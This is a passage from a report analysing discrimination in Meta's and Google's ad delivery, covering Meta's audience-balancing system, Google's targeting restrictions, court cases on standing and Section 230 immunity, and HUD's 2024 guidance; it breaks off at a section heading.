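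Small budgets could have affected the results in either direction. The VRS took a few hours to start working, so part of every one-day test ran without it. A month-long campaign might show a larger effect on variance and cost, but it might also give the system time to find cheaper ways to balance the audience. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so the 9.8% loss of reach is best read as a result for small, short campaigns.

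### Impressions or people

The paper also criticizes the settlement itself, first because variance counts impressions instead of people. Suppose an ad's eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, and Meta shows the ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex gets half the impressions, so the variance is zero. But men are 100 of the 101 people who see the ad, so the variance measured by reach is about 49%.

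Reach fits the purpose of housing law better than impressions do. HUD's regulation on where to advertise is about people who are denied information about housing, and a woman who never saw the ad gains nothing from another woman's seeing it 100 times. Counting impressions has some merit, since people often overlook an ad the first time, but the tenth showing is surely worth less than the first, and the settlement gives them equal weight. The example shows what the formula permits, but the experiment doesn't establish how often the VRS balances an audience through repeated showings.

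Ebadolahi, whose policy paper draws on the study and on feedback from two of its authors, adds that the VRS does not account for combinations of traits. If an ad's viewers are 500 Black women and 500 white men, and the eligible ratios are 50% for each race and sex, the variance is zero for both traits, even though no Black men or white women saw the ad.

### Leveling down

Leveling down means making groups more equal by giving the better-served group less, with no gain for the other. Suppose an ad is shown once each to 600 men and 400 women, and the eligible ratio is 50%. The variance is 10%. If Meta stops showing the ad to 200 of the men, the variance falls to zero, but the ad still reaches only 400 women. The settlement allows this because it sets no minimum for the total number of impressions.

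The six pairs with the hair ad show that the risk is real. In four of them, both groups had less reach with the VRS than without it. These were all three of the gender tests and one of the three race tests. In another race test, one group lost a substantial amount of reach and the other did not gain a corresponding amount. (The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, which did not change their conclusions.)

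With a fixed budget, higher prices can easily produce this result, because money shifted from one group to the other reaches fewer people. The researchers suggest requiring that the VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions. Since someone would have to pay for the extra impressions, they also propose that Meta change how it calculates prices so that it bears part of the cost.

It is less clear that a court could demand this under discrimination law. Most discrimination claims compare how a defendant treats different groups, and a defendant can end a disparity without making anyone better off. A settlement can go further if both sides agree, so the omission was a missed opportunity even if it wasn't a legal error.

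### Which ads the coverage targets can leave out

The coverage targets count an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million, so Meta could meet them by correcting small campaigns without correcting the largest.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers took nearly 33,000 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024 from Meta's public ad library. Together the ads had about 1.3 billion impressions, most of them from a few large campaigns. The race target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions allows 19% of them to exceed the 10% threshold and 39% to exceed the 5% threshold.

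| Ads allowed to miss the threshold | Impressions affected if Meta picks the largest ads | Impressions affected if the ads are random |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1.03 billion (78.9%) | 250 million (19%) |
| 39% | 1.19 billion (90.3%) | 517 million (39%) |

These figures show what the terms allow Meta to do, and there is no evidence that Meta did it. They also depend on the assumption that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do. The researchers cite Meta data that is consistent with that assumption, but a landlord with one apartment to let has less reason than a presidential candidate to buy a huge campaign.

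Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence that Meta was not exempting larger ads. In the October 2024 report, coverage for race was slightly higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. If Meta were exempting larger ads, one might expect the opposite. But 1,000 impressions is still a small campaign, and exempting only ads with a million impressions would hardly change either figure.

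Meta's table already includes the impressions of every ad, so Guidehouse could answer the question by adding up the impressions of the ads that missed the threshold and reporting their share of the total. The researchers recommend this kind of analysis, along with separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns.

### Splitting the budget

The researchers then compared the VRS with budget splitting, in which each demographic group gets its own campaign. They credit Lodewijk Gelauff, Ashish Goel and colleagues with developing a more sophisticated version and testing it in 2020, two years before the federal settlement.

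In the 2025 version, the researchers ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. They used the same six ads and made 36 comparisons. In the vast majority, the split campaigns reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men than the VRS campaign did. Since the total budget was the same, the split campaigns also cost less per person reached.

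The paper shows these results in charts and gives no average gain. It also gives no variance figures for the split campaigns, so it doesn't show how closely their combined audiences matched the baseline. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. If it costs 2 cents to reach a woman and 1.6 cents to reach a man, an advertiser who spends $10 on each group reaches 500 women and 625 men. Spending $11.11 on women and $8.89 on men would reach about 556 of each, but the advertiser has to learn the prices first.

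Even so, the comparison seriously weakens any claim that making an audience fairer must reduce reach. A crude method that any advertiser could understand did better on reach and cost than a system Meta's engineers had spent more than a year building.

US restrictions on targeting make using it difficult. An employer can't set aside half its budget for women without an option to target by gender, and that option would also let the employer exclude women. Google's restrictions create a similar obstacle. The 2019 settlement did not limit the uploading of customer lists, so a landlord with the right data might still try uploading four separate lists. Each campaign would openly select people by race and sex, and the landlord would have to persuade a court to judge the four campaigns together.

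The researchers suggest that Meta could split the budget on the advertiser's behalf, using the kind of estimates it already makes for the VRS. Meta has other tools that divide budgets automatically, so the researchers don't expect this to take much engineering. But Meta designed the VRS to work without using any individual user's race or sex, and to split budgets, Meta would have to assign each person to a group before showing the ad. A user could call that disparate treatment, even if the purpose was to balance the audience. BISG's errors would also put many people in the wrong campaign.

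## Google's ad rules since 2020

In October 2020, Google stopped employers in the United States and Canada from targeting ads by gender, which gets in the way of budget splitting. Google did not change how it chooses which people in the targeted audience see an ad.

### What Google removed

On June 11, 2020, Google vice president Spencer (2020) announced in *Upcoming update to housing, employment, and credit advertising policies* that advertisers in these three fields could no longer target or exclude people by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. Google's older ban on targeting by traits such as race and religion stayed in place.

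The rule took effect on October 19, according to Google's *Update to Personalized advertising policies* (2020). It applies to ads that people see in the United States and Canada, wherever the advertiser is based. A company hiring in several countries can therefore still use the restricted options elsewhere, subject to local law.

Advertisers could avoid a demographic group by unticking its box or by lowering their bids for it, so an employer could have left every box ticked and bid far less for women. Google's *FAQs related to the update to the Personalized advertising policy* told advertisers to remove bid adjustments for demographic groups. The same page lists "services for job seekers" as covered by the policy and "career advice" as possibly exempt. The executive coaching ads that Google showed mostly to male browsers in 2014 could fall into either category.

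Spencer wrote that Google had worked closely with HUD on the changes "for some time" and appreciated its guidance. On the same day, HUD's *Department Issues Statement on Major Online Advertiser's Efforts* (2020) said that the new policy aligned Google's rules more closely with the Fair Housing Act. Neither announcement said what HUD had asked for or whether it had examined Google's ad delivery.

### The rules in 2026

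As of August 2026 the restrictions were much the same but covered more financial products. Google widened "credit" to "consumer finance" in February 2024, according to PPC Land's *Google tightens Demand Gen and Discovery ad serving for sensitive categories* (2026). Google's *Personalized advertising* lists checking accounts and debt management as examples of consumer finance. It also allows certain US government employers to target ads by a restricted trait when it is a genuine requirement of the job.

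The table combines Google's *Restricted targeting in personalised advertising* with the more detailed FAQ from 2020.

| Type of targeting | Rule for housing, job and consumer finance ads in the US and Canada |
|---|---|
| Gender, age, parental status, marital status | Barred |
| Location | No ZIP codes; cities and circles of at least 1 km radius allowed |
| Google's ready-made audiences, such as people interested in a subject | Allowed, except those based on a barred trait |
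| Household income, home ownership, education | Allowed |
| Customer lists | Allowed, unless the advertiser used a barred trait or ZIP codes to build the list |

Google's location rule is much weaker than the one Facebook accepted in 2019. A circle with a 1 km radius covers about 1.2 square miles, compared with about 700 for Facebook's 15-mile minimum. A landlord can therefore target a white neighborhood but not the one beside it, without using a ZIP code. Google also relies on advertisers to check their own customer lists, so it may miss a list built using a barred trait.

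These rules apply only to the advertiser's settings. They do not limit how far an ad's audience may differ from the people who could have seen it, and they do not change Google's auction or click predictions. Google still reports an ad's results by age and gender, so an employer can see a skew like the one Wu measured, but the employer can respond only indirectly, for example by moving the ad to other sites.

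### The "unknown" box

Google sorts users into three gender categories for advertisers: male, female and unknown. The unknown category includes people whose gender Google can't infer and people who have entered a custom gender or chosen not to state one. For several months after the 2020 change, advertisers could still exclude this group from job, housing and credit ads.

The Markup's *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude Nonbinary People* (2021) identified two job ads on YouTube that excluded nonbinary people, one from FedEx and one from Dewey Pest Control, a California-based chain. Its reporters used targeting notices collected by Ad Observer, a New York University project. The notices showed only that the employers had targeted by gender, but a Google spokesperson confirmed which gender box they had unticked. Google reviewed its records and found that about 100 advertisers,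 out of many thousands, had done the same in the restricted fields.

It isn't clear that any of them meant to exclude nonbinary people. Some may only have wanted to avoid users Google knew little about. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told The Markup that deliberate exclusion could arguably be sex discrimination under Title VII, but that there was no case law on the question.

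Google promised to close the gap within weeks, and its FAQ now requires advertisers to leave all three gender boxes ticked. But the FAQ still allows them to exclude the unknown group for age and parental status, so an employer can keep a job ad from people whose age Google has not worked out. The Markup reported that Google's rules barred the use of household income for these ads, but the FAQ lists income as unrestricted and the 2026 rules do not include it among the barred traits.

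### A campaign that aimed for equal numbers

Ads for public services fall outside the policy, so the state agency that Corpus and Koenecke studied could target by gender. It was advertising a website with tax information, support services and grants for people starting a business. The study covered two campaigns, which ran for 31 weeks in 2024 with the same ads, keywords and average daily budget of $65. The agency set one to maximize clicks and the other to maximize conversions, which here meant a second click on a useful link within the website.

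Among users with a gender label, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign. The paper reports no consistent skew in the conversion campaign because the weekly figures fluctuated, but over the whole period that campaign leaned slightly toward women by the paper's own 99% confidence test. Men who saw the click campaign's ads clicked more often than women did. This may explain that campaign's skew, since a system that maximizes clicks would tend to favor men, but the researchers could not confirm it.

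To correct the skew, the researchers split each campaign into one for men and one for women, each with half the budget. Google doesn't let advertisers target users of unknown gender by themselves, only together with men or women, so the researchers alternated between adding these users to the men's campaign and adding them to the women's. They ran the split for six weeks in early 2025.

The results below separate the campaigns that included unlabeled users from those that did not. All the percentages are men's shares among labeled users.

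| Measure | Original campaign | One gender plus unlabeled users | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, click campaign | 56.3% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Impressions, click campaign | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Impressions, conversion campaign | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that the split with unlabeled users reduced skew, but this overstates the result for the click campaign. The 99% confidence interval for men's share of impressions runs from 53.3% to 56.1%, which includes the original figure and excludes 50%. At the scale of the original campaign, the split would have shown the ads to about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 more under the gender-only campaigns. Men's share of spending moved further toward 50%, but its interval (49.5% to 56.8%) includes both 50% and the original 56.3%.

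Equal spending did not produce equal impressions, partly because women cost more to reach in the gender-only campaigns, as on Facebook. Because of this price difference, even a neutral-looking rule can skew delivery. Google's advertising grants for nonprofits, for instance, limit bids to $2.00 a click, and the researchers want Google to drop the limit because it could keep nonprofits from reaching the more expensive group.

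Narrower targeting also raised the overall cost per thousand impressions, which was lowest for the original campaigns, higher for the campaigns that included unlabeled users, and highest for the gender-only campaigns. This is consistent with the 2025 experiment in which split campaigns on Meta cost less than the VRS, because the original campaigns here had no correction. The size of the increase is uncertain because the split campaigns ran in different months from the originals and for a much shorter time, and new campaigns often perform erratically while Google's system gathers data.

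### How a balanced audience can leave people out

The gender-only campaigns moved impressions furthest toward equality in the click campaign, but they reached no unlabeled users. In an invented example, 1,000 people search for help starting a business, and Google labels 400 of them male, 350 female and 250 unknown. If the agency's ads reach 300 people in each labeled group, men's share is 50%. The 250 unlabeled people see no ads, but the 50% figure doesn't reflect this because it counts only labeled users.

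The omission matters because some groups are more likely to lack labels. Corpus and Koenecke cite research that links missing labels to nonbinary identity and to a small online footprint, which is more common among poorer people. An agency offering public support may especially want to reach both groups. If it split its budget in the simplest way, it would exclude the same users that FedEx had excluded, even though it meant to make the campaign fairer.

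Including users without a gender label makes the skew harder to measure because nobody knows how many are men, so the researchers simulated several possibilities. If half of the unlabeled users were men, the results changed little. If 58% were men, a marketing company's estimate for all Google users, the audience looked more male than it did from the labels alone.

### Why Google has faced less legal pressure than Meta

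Google has had no federal settlement like Meta's and no court-supervised system like the VRS. (Corpus and Koenecke date the VRS to 2024, but the Justice Department's record shows that Meta launched it for housing ads in January 2023.)

On the day HUD charged Facebook in March 2019, a HUD spokesman confirmed that the department had also sent letters to Google and Twitter about their ad systems, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *HUD accuses Facebook of housing bias, reviews Google, Twitter ads* (2019). Google responded by citing its existing ban on sensitive categories. HUD's next public step on Google appears to have been its June 2020 statement of approval.

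Facebook was easier to accuse than Google because it had faced a formal HUD complaint and five private legal actions, and had let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", whereas Google's rules forbade targeting by race. But Google was also open to accusation, because it let housing advertisers select people by gender and parental status, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination based on sex and familial status. Google removed these options in October 2020, about a year after Facebook's new portal had done so.

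Facebook and Google also dealt differently with HUD, at least in public. Facebook complained in 2019 that HUD had "insisted on access to sensitive information" such as user data without adequate safeguards, while Google and HUD each spoke of working together. Neither Google nor HUD has said that Google avoided a charge by cooperating. Google's change to its targeting rules can't fully explain why it avoided one, because Facebook had agreed to a similar change days before HUD charged it.

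Google's search business may have helped too. When someone types "apartments in Cleveland", the query helps determine which ads they see, whereas on a social feed the platform makes more of that choice. Search services also tend to have more logged-out users, whose demographic traits are harder to infer. Whether these differences influenced HUD is conjecture, and the argument doesn't apply to YouTube or the other websites where Google places ads.

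There is also less outside evidence about Google's ad delivery than about Facebook's. Apart from the early audits, it consists mainly of Wu's thesis, the agency study and a European test by the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. This might help explain why regulators did not act against Google later, but it can't explain why they did not act in 2019, when HUD charged Facebook before the main delivery audits had appeared.

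### The California case over age

The closest thing to a counterpart is a private age discrimination suit that Richard Haynie and Constance Galloway, then 66 and 63, filed against Google in 2024. They sued because insurance and financial advertisers had used Google's tools to hide ads from older people, according to Shopifreaks' *Ad trade groups back Google’s appeal to kill a California class action* (2026). They want to represent other users in a class action under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a California law against discrimination by businesses.

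On June 11, 2026, a Santa Clara County court refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, are enough to support a claim. It has not decided whether Google broke the law. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Google, argues that the order turns ordinary age-based advertising into a civil rights violation. Damages in a class action could be large because the Unruh Act provides for at least $4,000 per violation.

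Techdirt's *Another California Court Has Now Broken Media Advertising* (2026) objects that an ad is not itself the product, so a person who doesn't see the ad has not been refused anything. The objection has some force for a bank account that anyone can look up, but less for an offer that people are unlikely to find without the ad.

The suit overlaps with Google's policy, which has barred age targeting for banking products since February 2024. The policy's examples do not include insurance, so advertisers can probably still target insurance ads by age. Because the claim concerns the tools Google gives advertisers, a win for the plaintiffs would not necessarily affect how Google chooses viewers within the audience an advertiser selects. Google has asked a state appeals court to overturn the order, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Google LLC v. Superior Court of California* (2026) listed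 that request as pending in August 2026.

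## Private lawsuits over ad delivery and the platforms' immunity defence

Anyone who sues over an ad's audience has to show that she was harmed by not seeing the ad. If she sues the platform, she also has to overcome its Section 230 immunity from liability for other people's content. Most rulings on these two issues came on early motions to dismiss, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. A plaintiff who survives the motion still has to prove her claims, but she can usually demand the company's internal records, which outside auditors never see.

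### Harm from an unseen ad

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has *standing*, which requires a real and personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 54-year-old woman from Washington, D.C., sued Facebook in 2019 because financial companies' ads had not reached women or older people. She challenged the targeting menus, the lookalike tool and the delivery algorithm together.

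In *Opiotennione v. Facebook, Inc.* (2020), a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the plaintiff's suit. One of the ads she cited offered loans to people of certain military ranks, but she did not claim to be in the military, so missing it had not harmed her. Ads for a debit card and two bank accounts were more relevant to her, but she had said only that she wanted to see them so that she could consider applying. The judge required her to be qualified for the product and actually interested in applying. *Bradley v. T-Mobile*, decided by the same court earlier that year, had set the same condition for people challenging age limits on Facebook job ads. The condition is hard for job seekers to meet because they must first find out about a vacancy whose ad they did not receive.

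Opiotennione also sued several property management companies that had limited apartment ads to users aged 50 or younger. This time she said that she had been looking for a rental and would have clicked on the ads and applied. She lost again in *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), decided by the Fourth Circuit. Her search involving these companies had consisted only of scrolling through her Facebook feed. She had not asked them for anything, and their websites gave everyone the same rental information.

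The judges added that she might not have seen the ads even without the age limit. The companies had also selected people by other traits, such as an interest in pets or luxury goods, and Facebook's algorithm then chose among the people who matched. In an example from another case, Liapes v. Facebook, an advertiser selects 500,000 people and buys 50,000 impressions. At most one person in ten sees the ad, so someone the advertiser excluded would probably have missed it anyway.

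That argument weakens as the number of ads grows. If a person excluded from 20 ads would otherwise have had an independent 10% chance of seeing each one, their chance of seeing at least one would have been 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The court did not combine the chances. Its reasoning lets an advertiser that openly excluded older people defend itself by pointing to the platform's algorithm.

### A side-by-side search

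Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, was looking for a home in Manhattan in 2018 and 2019. According to her complaint, she searched Facebook Marketplace, the site's section for classified ads, and found nothing. She and a white friend then sat side by side and searched with the same criteria. The friend received more housing ads, for places that Vargas preferred.

In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), a case in the Northern District of California, Facebook had objected that an earlier version of the complaint gave no facts about how the plaintiffs had searched. The trial judge, William Orrick, also dismissed the later version. MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Discrimination Claims Over Former Ad-Targeting Options* quotes his view that the plaintiffs "assume (but plead no facts to support)" that advertisers had excluded them.

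In the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), two of the three appeal judges disagreed with the lower court. They held that Vargas did not have to identify particular ads, because her whole complaint was that Facebook had hidden them. They also thought it plausible that at least one of the extra ads her friend saw was paid, though some might have been free Marketplace listings, to which the targeting tools did not apply. If Vargas could not prove this later, she would lose at that stage. The dissenting judge answered that paid ads are labelled "Sponsored", so Vargas could have said whether her friend saw any. He also thought the plaintiffs had not ruled out a simpler explanation, that nobody was advertising suitable homes.

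The search is weak as an experiment because two people, unlike the simulated browsers that Datta and colleagues used, can differ in browsing history, friends and age as well as ethnicity. But Vargas had asked for housing information and received less than someone who asked for the same thing, whereas Opiotennione had not asked for any. The Fourth Circuit drew this distinction in a footnote, so the two courts don't openly contradict each other. The distinction is hard to apply to ads in a feed, which people receive without asking.

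### When a platform becomes a co-developer

Under the test the Ninth Circuit applied, a platform is immune if it is an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else provided the information at issue. Orrick had found Facebook immune because its tools were neutral, in that all kinds of advertisers could use them and none had to use them to discriminate.

The appeal judges relied instead on a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a site for people renting out or looking for rooms. Users had to state their sex and sexual orientation and choose from a menu the kinds of people they would live with. The site lost its immunity because it had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. Facebook had likewise created the categories, decided which users belonged in each, and given housing advertisers menus for excluding them. Facebook's advertisers could choose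 to exclude no one, but this did not distinguish the case, since Roommates.com users could also accept everyone. The judges also noted that Facebook had promoted its tools to housing advertisers with "success stories" from the industry, which made it harder to call the tools neutral.

This reasoning concerns targeting menus and does not address a case in which an advertiser excluded nobody and the platform still showed the ad mostly to men. The ruling is also unpublished, so later courts do not have to follow it.

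### Liapes v. Facebook

In 2020, Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman without life insurance, sued in a California state court, alleging that age and gender settings had kept insurance ads from her. One insurer had limited its ad to people aged 25 to 45, and another to men aged 30 to 49. Her lawyers had brought the same claims in a federal case, apparently Opiotennione's, and they revised her complaint after the federal court dismissed that case. In the revised complaint, she said that she would have qualified for the insurance and applied for a quote, the kind of detail that Opiotennione had left out.

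Liapes's claim rested on the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers only intentional discrimination, so a skewed audience would not be enough. The trial court found that Facebook's tools were neutral and dismissed the case. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). Facebook required users to state their age and gender, and required advertisers to set the age and gender of their audience, though the default included all adults. Its training course suggested that a business with mostly female customers might "exclude men". Liapes also alleged that the lookalike tool and the delivery algorithm used age and gender directly. The judges reasoned that tools that expressly rely on those traits are not neutral, so her claim concerned unequal treatment and not merely unequal effects.

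Evidence of unequal effects can still help such a plaintiff, because a court may treat it as a sign of intent. Liapes quoted a study that found skewed delivery "despite neutral targeting parameters", apparently the 2019 experiment by Ali and colleagues. The judges also rejected profit as an excuse. A business may offer a discount to anyone with a coupon, but it may not offer one only to women because that brings in more money. The usual defence of skewed delivery, that the algorithm looks for people likely to respond, may therefore fail in California if the algorithm uses sex to find them.

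The judges followed Roommates.com and Vargas on Section 230 and extended their reasoning to ad delivery. The algorithm allegedly excluded women and older people even when the advertiser had not asked it to, which made Facebook "more akin to a content developer". Datta and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that a platform would lose its immunity if its own model steered an unlawful ad.

California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2024, according to Outten & Golden's *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook’s Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook* (2024). The appeal court had assumed that Liapes's complaint was true when it said Facebook "expressly uses age and gender" to decide who receives ads. She still has to prove this allegation, but Outten & Golden, the law firm representing her, wrote that the court had ruled it was true.

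Her claim becomes much harder to win if Meta can show that its algorithm never receives a user's age or gender and relies only on behaviour. A black-box audit can't determine this, because outsiders can't see the algorithm's inputs. The case went back to the trial court, which does not appear to have decided whether Facebook discriminated. The appellate opinion is published, unlike Vargas, so California trial courts have to follow it, including the one hearing the age discrimination case against Google.

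### The argument for immunity

Deciding which reader sees which item is a large part of what a publisher does, and Section 230 expressly covers services with tools for choosing content. Feeds and recommendation systems, like ad delivery, use personal data to choose what each user sees. If choosing content this way made a platform its co-author, few services that rank posts or suggest videos would keep their immunity.

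Earlier decisions offer some support for the platforms' immunity defence. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit held that a website was immune in a case about illegal drug sales, even though its software had recommended discussions to users and sent them notifications. A California court treated YouTube's restrictions on who could watch certain videos as editorial decisions. Even the Roommates.com judges said that a housing site could let users filter messages by their own criteria, though some might use this to screen out people of a particular race, as long as the site didn't require discriminatory criteria.

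Another weakness of the co-developer reasoning is that it is hard to identify the information Facebook helped to develop. The text of an insurance ad is the same whoever sees it, and nothing in the text of these ads was unlawful. Goldman (2023), in *Does California’s Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, objects that the Liapes judges treated publishing an ad as if it were a retail sale, and adds that insurers routinely set prices by age and gender. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the Vargas decision had made the rule for neutral tools ambiguous and could discourage new uses of algorithms.

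The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, supported the request for review of Liapes. ICLE (2023) argued that on a service as large as Facebook, some correlation between ad delivery and protected traits is probably inevitable, even if nobody excludes anyone on purpose. If platforms were liable for every such correlation, they would have almost no way to comply. This is a good reason not to infer intent from a small skew, but a weaker answer to Liapes's allegation that Facebook used age and gender directly.

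Two rulings on scam ads in March 2026 depended on whether the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had helped make the ads. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reported that investors could proceed against Meta because they alleged that the scammers had used its generative AI tools. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that another suit failed because the plaintiffs did not allege that Meta had co-created the ads. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reported that in July a judge dismissed two suits over Meta's AI tools on a separate ground, federal securities law. These cases concern the content of ads rather than their delivery, but they suggest that a platform may be more exposed to liability when it helps an advertiser write an ad than when it only chooses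 who sees it.

### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights nonprofit in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in the District's local court in February 2025. Its complaint alleges that Meta's delivery system steers for-profit college ads toward Black users and public college ads toward white users. The nonprofit did not object to the content of any ad or to any advertiser's targeting.

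The center sued under the D.C. Human Rights Act, which requires businesses that serve the public to give everyone equal enjoyment of their services. It argued that personalized ads are one of Meta's services. It also sued under the District's consumer protection law, because Meta tells users that it chooses ads for their relevance and value but does not tell them that race plays a part.

The center cited Imana and colleagues' 2024 audit of education ads as evidence of steering. It also described data that Meta's software might use to distinguish users by race. Users join groups with names such as "Black Girls RUN! Washington, D.C." and can choose a skin color for their avatars. Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded clicks about students' ethnicity. These details make the claim more plausible, but they do not show that the delivery algorithm used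 any of the data.

On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

| Meta's argument | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| The center did not identify consumers who could have sued in their own right | A public interest group may sue for a class of consumers, here Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District |
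| The Human Rights Act's clause on ads should govern the case and bars the claim | That clause covers ads that indicate a refusal to serve someone, and this claim is about who receives ads |
| The center did not adequately allege intent or an unjustified disparate impact | It alleged unequal service based on race, and linked the delivery algorithm to a racial disparity |
| The center identified no misleading statement | It pointed to Meta's claims about relevance, and the law does not require that anyone was actually misled |
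| Section 230 bars the claims | The alleged harm comes from Meta's steering, not from the advertisers' content |

If delivering ads is a service, a plaintiff can claim that the service was unequal without showing that anything was wrong with the ad. This avoids the dispute under the Fair Housing Act over what a neutral ad can "indicate".

Opiotennione had relied on the same two District laws against the property managers, but she sued in federal court. Her case failed under constitutional standing rules, which do not bind the District's courts in the same way. The consumer protection law also has its own test for public interest groups. A plaintiff's choice of court can therefore determine whether anyone examines how a company delivered its ads.

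The D.C. Superior Court also differed from the California judges in its reason for finding that Section 230 did not bar the suit. It held that the center was not suing over third-party content, so it did not need to find that Meta was a co-developer. This reasoning fits the facts of ad delivery better, but Meta can still argue on appeal that deciding who receives an ad is itself publishing. The judge noted that neither the US Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had settled the part of the test she relied on.

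In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025), who previously led the legal team that developed the lawsuit, compares the dispute to railroad segregation. In 1941 and 1950 the Supreme Court refused to let railroads justify unequal service by pointing to lower demand among Black passengers. Brody argues that a platform likewise can't defend steering by showing that most members of a group prefer one kind of ad, because each user has a right to equal treatment as an individual. The comparison is a strong reply to the defence that ads follow average interests. But the railroads refused passengers a service they had asked for, while the college ads in the 2024 audit reached both Black and white users, in different proportions.

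The center still has to prove its case. Meta objected that the complaint did not say how many Black users in the District, if any, had received ads for for-profit colleges, but the judge said this did not affect standing. The 2024 audit can't provide that number because it targeted voters elsewhere, mainly in North Carolina. Meta's delivery records could, if the center obtains them. Meta can also offer a justification for any disparity.

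The judge ordered Meta to file its answer by August 14, 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing, and as of late 2026 the court does not appear to have ruled on whether Meta discriminated.

### The truckers' charge over job ads

In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking, an association of women truck drivers, filed an EEOC charge against Meta. It alleged that the company's delivery system steered job ads by sex and age, and argued that Meta was acting as an employment agency. This argument suits ad delivery better than targeting menus, because a company that receives a job opening and decides whom to tell about it is doing something close to making referrals. Meta can reply that it sells advertising space and does not put anyone forward for a job.

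Filing a charge with the EEOC does not require the standing needed to sue in federal court. If the association later sued, it would probably have to find drivers who were qualified for and interested in particular jobs but had not received the ads for them. The EEOC does not appear to have published a finding on the charge, so the employment agency argument remains untested.

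## US federal policy on discriminatory ads from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 HUD issued guidance warning platforms that their ad delivery could break the Fair Housing Act even when the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. HUD withdrew the guidance less than 17 months later. By then President Trump had ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate impact, the legal theory that best fits most outside audits of ad delivery.

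### What HUD advised in 2024

On April 29, HUD (2024) issued guidance to companies on how it interpreted the law for ads for rentals, home sales, mortgages and home insurance. The guidance wasn't binding. In HUD's view, anyone who plays "a substantial role" in a discriminatory housing outcome can be liable, including a company that provides no housing.

A landlord might break the law by hiding a rental ad from families with children, even out of concern that the building's stairs or pool were unsafe. HUD also warned against proxies such as census blocks, spoken language and diaper purchases. Showing an ad disproportionately to one group could also be unlawful, such as when a lender aimed high-cost loans at people with limited English.

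In another of HUD's examples, a property manager advertises the same apartment in Black and white neighborhoods but adds "no criminal records!" only to the version for Black neighborhoods. An audit that only counted viewers could miss this, because both groups see an ad for the apartment.

HUD suggested that platforms consider dropping lookalike audiences and uploaded customer lists for housing ads. This went further than the 2019 settlement, which had not restricted customer lists. If a real estate agent uploads the names of people who attended an open house, and they were all white, an ad sent to that list can reach only white people. A lookalike audience based on the list may then add more people like them.

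### Delivery algorithms and testing

HUD illustrated the risk in ad delivery with the example of a mortgage lender that targets a whole metropolitan area to avoid favoring white neighborhoods. The platform predicts that people in wealthier, whiter neighborhoods are more likely to respond and shows the ad only to them. HUD saw similar risks when platforms show ads to viewers of the same race as the people pictured, and when advertisers must pay more in auctions to reach women.

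It also warned about predictions that are more certain for some users than for others. In an invented example, a platform predicts a 2% chance of a click for two users but has less data on the second. Its margin of error is 0.2 percentage points for the first user and 0.8 for the second. If it ranks ads cautiously by subtracting the margin, the chances become 1.8% and 1.2%. At a bid of $2 a click, the ad is worth 3.6¢ for the first user and 2.4¢ for the second, so a rival ad worth 3¢ would win only the second user. A platform that deliberately explores uncertain cases would instead rank the ad higher for the second user. But if a cautious platform has less data on Black users, they will miss more ads even when its average prediction for them is the same.

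HUD recommended regular testing of the whole advertising system, for example by running pairs of ads for equivalent homes at the same time and comparing who saw them. Imana and colleagues had paired job ads in much the same way in 2021. A platform can run such tests better than outsiders because it can see every bid and prediction. HUD also told platforms to look for less discriminatory models, check that predictions work equally well for each group, and keep or publish records of their audits. It did not specify how large a difference would be unlawful.

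Advertisers were supposed to monitor their own results "to the extent possible", but they can do little to monitor results by race because the platforms' reports omit it.

HUD's footnotes cite many of the main audits, including Speicher and colleagues on proxies, Sapiezynski and colleagues on lookalike audiences, Ali and colleagues on the effect of an ad's content, and an account of Lambrecht and Tucker's work on the cost of reaching women. HUD also cited Kaplan and colleagues for the claim that platforms steer ads picturing Black or white families, though that study's main tests used single faces in career and job ads. Applying these studies to housing is reasonable, but few of them tested housing ads.

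### How HUD withdrew the guidance

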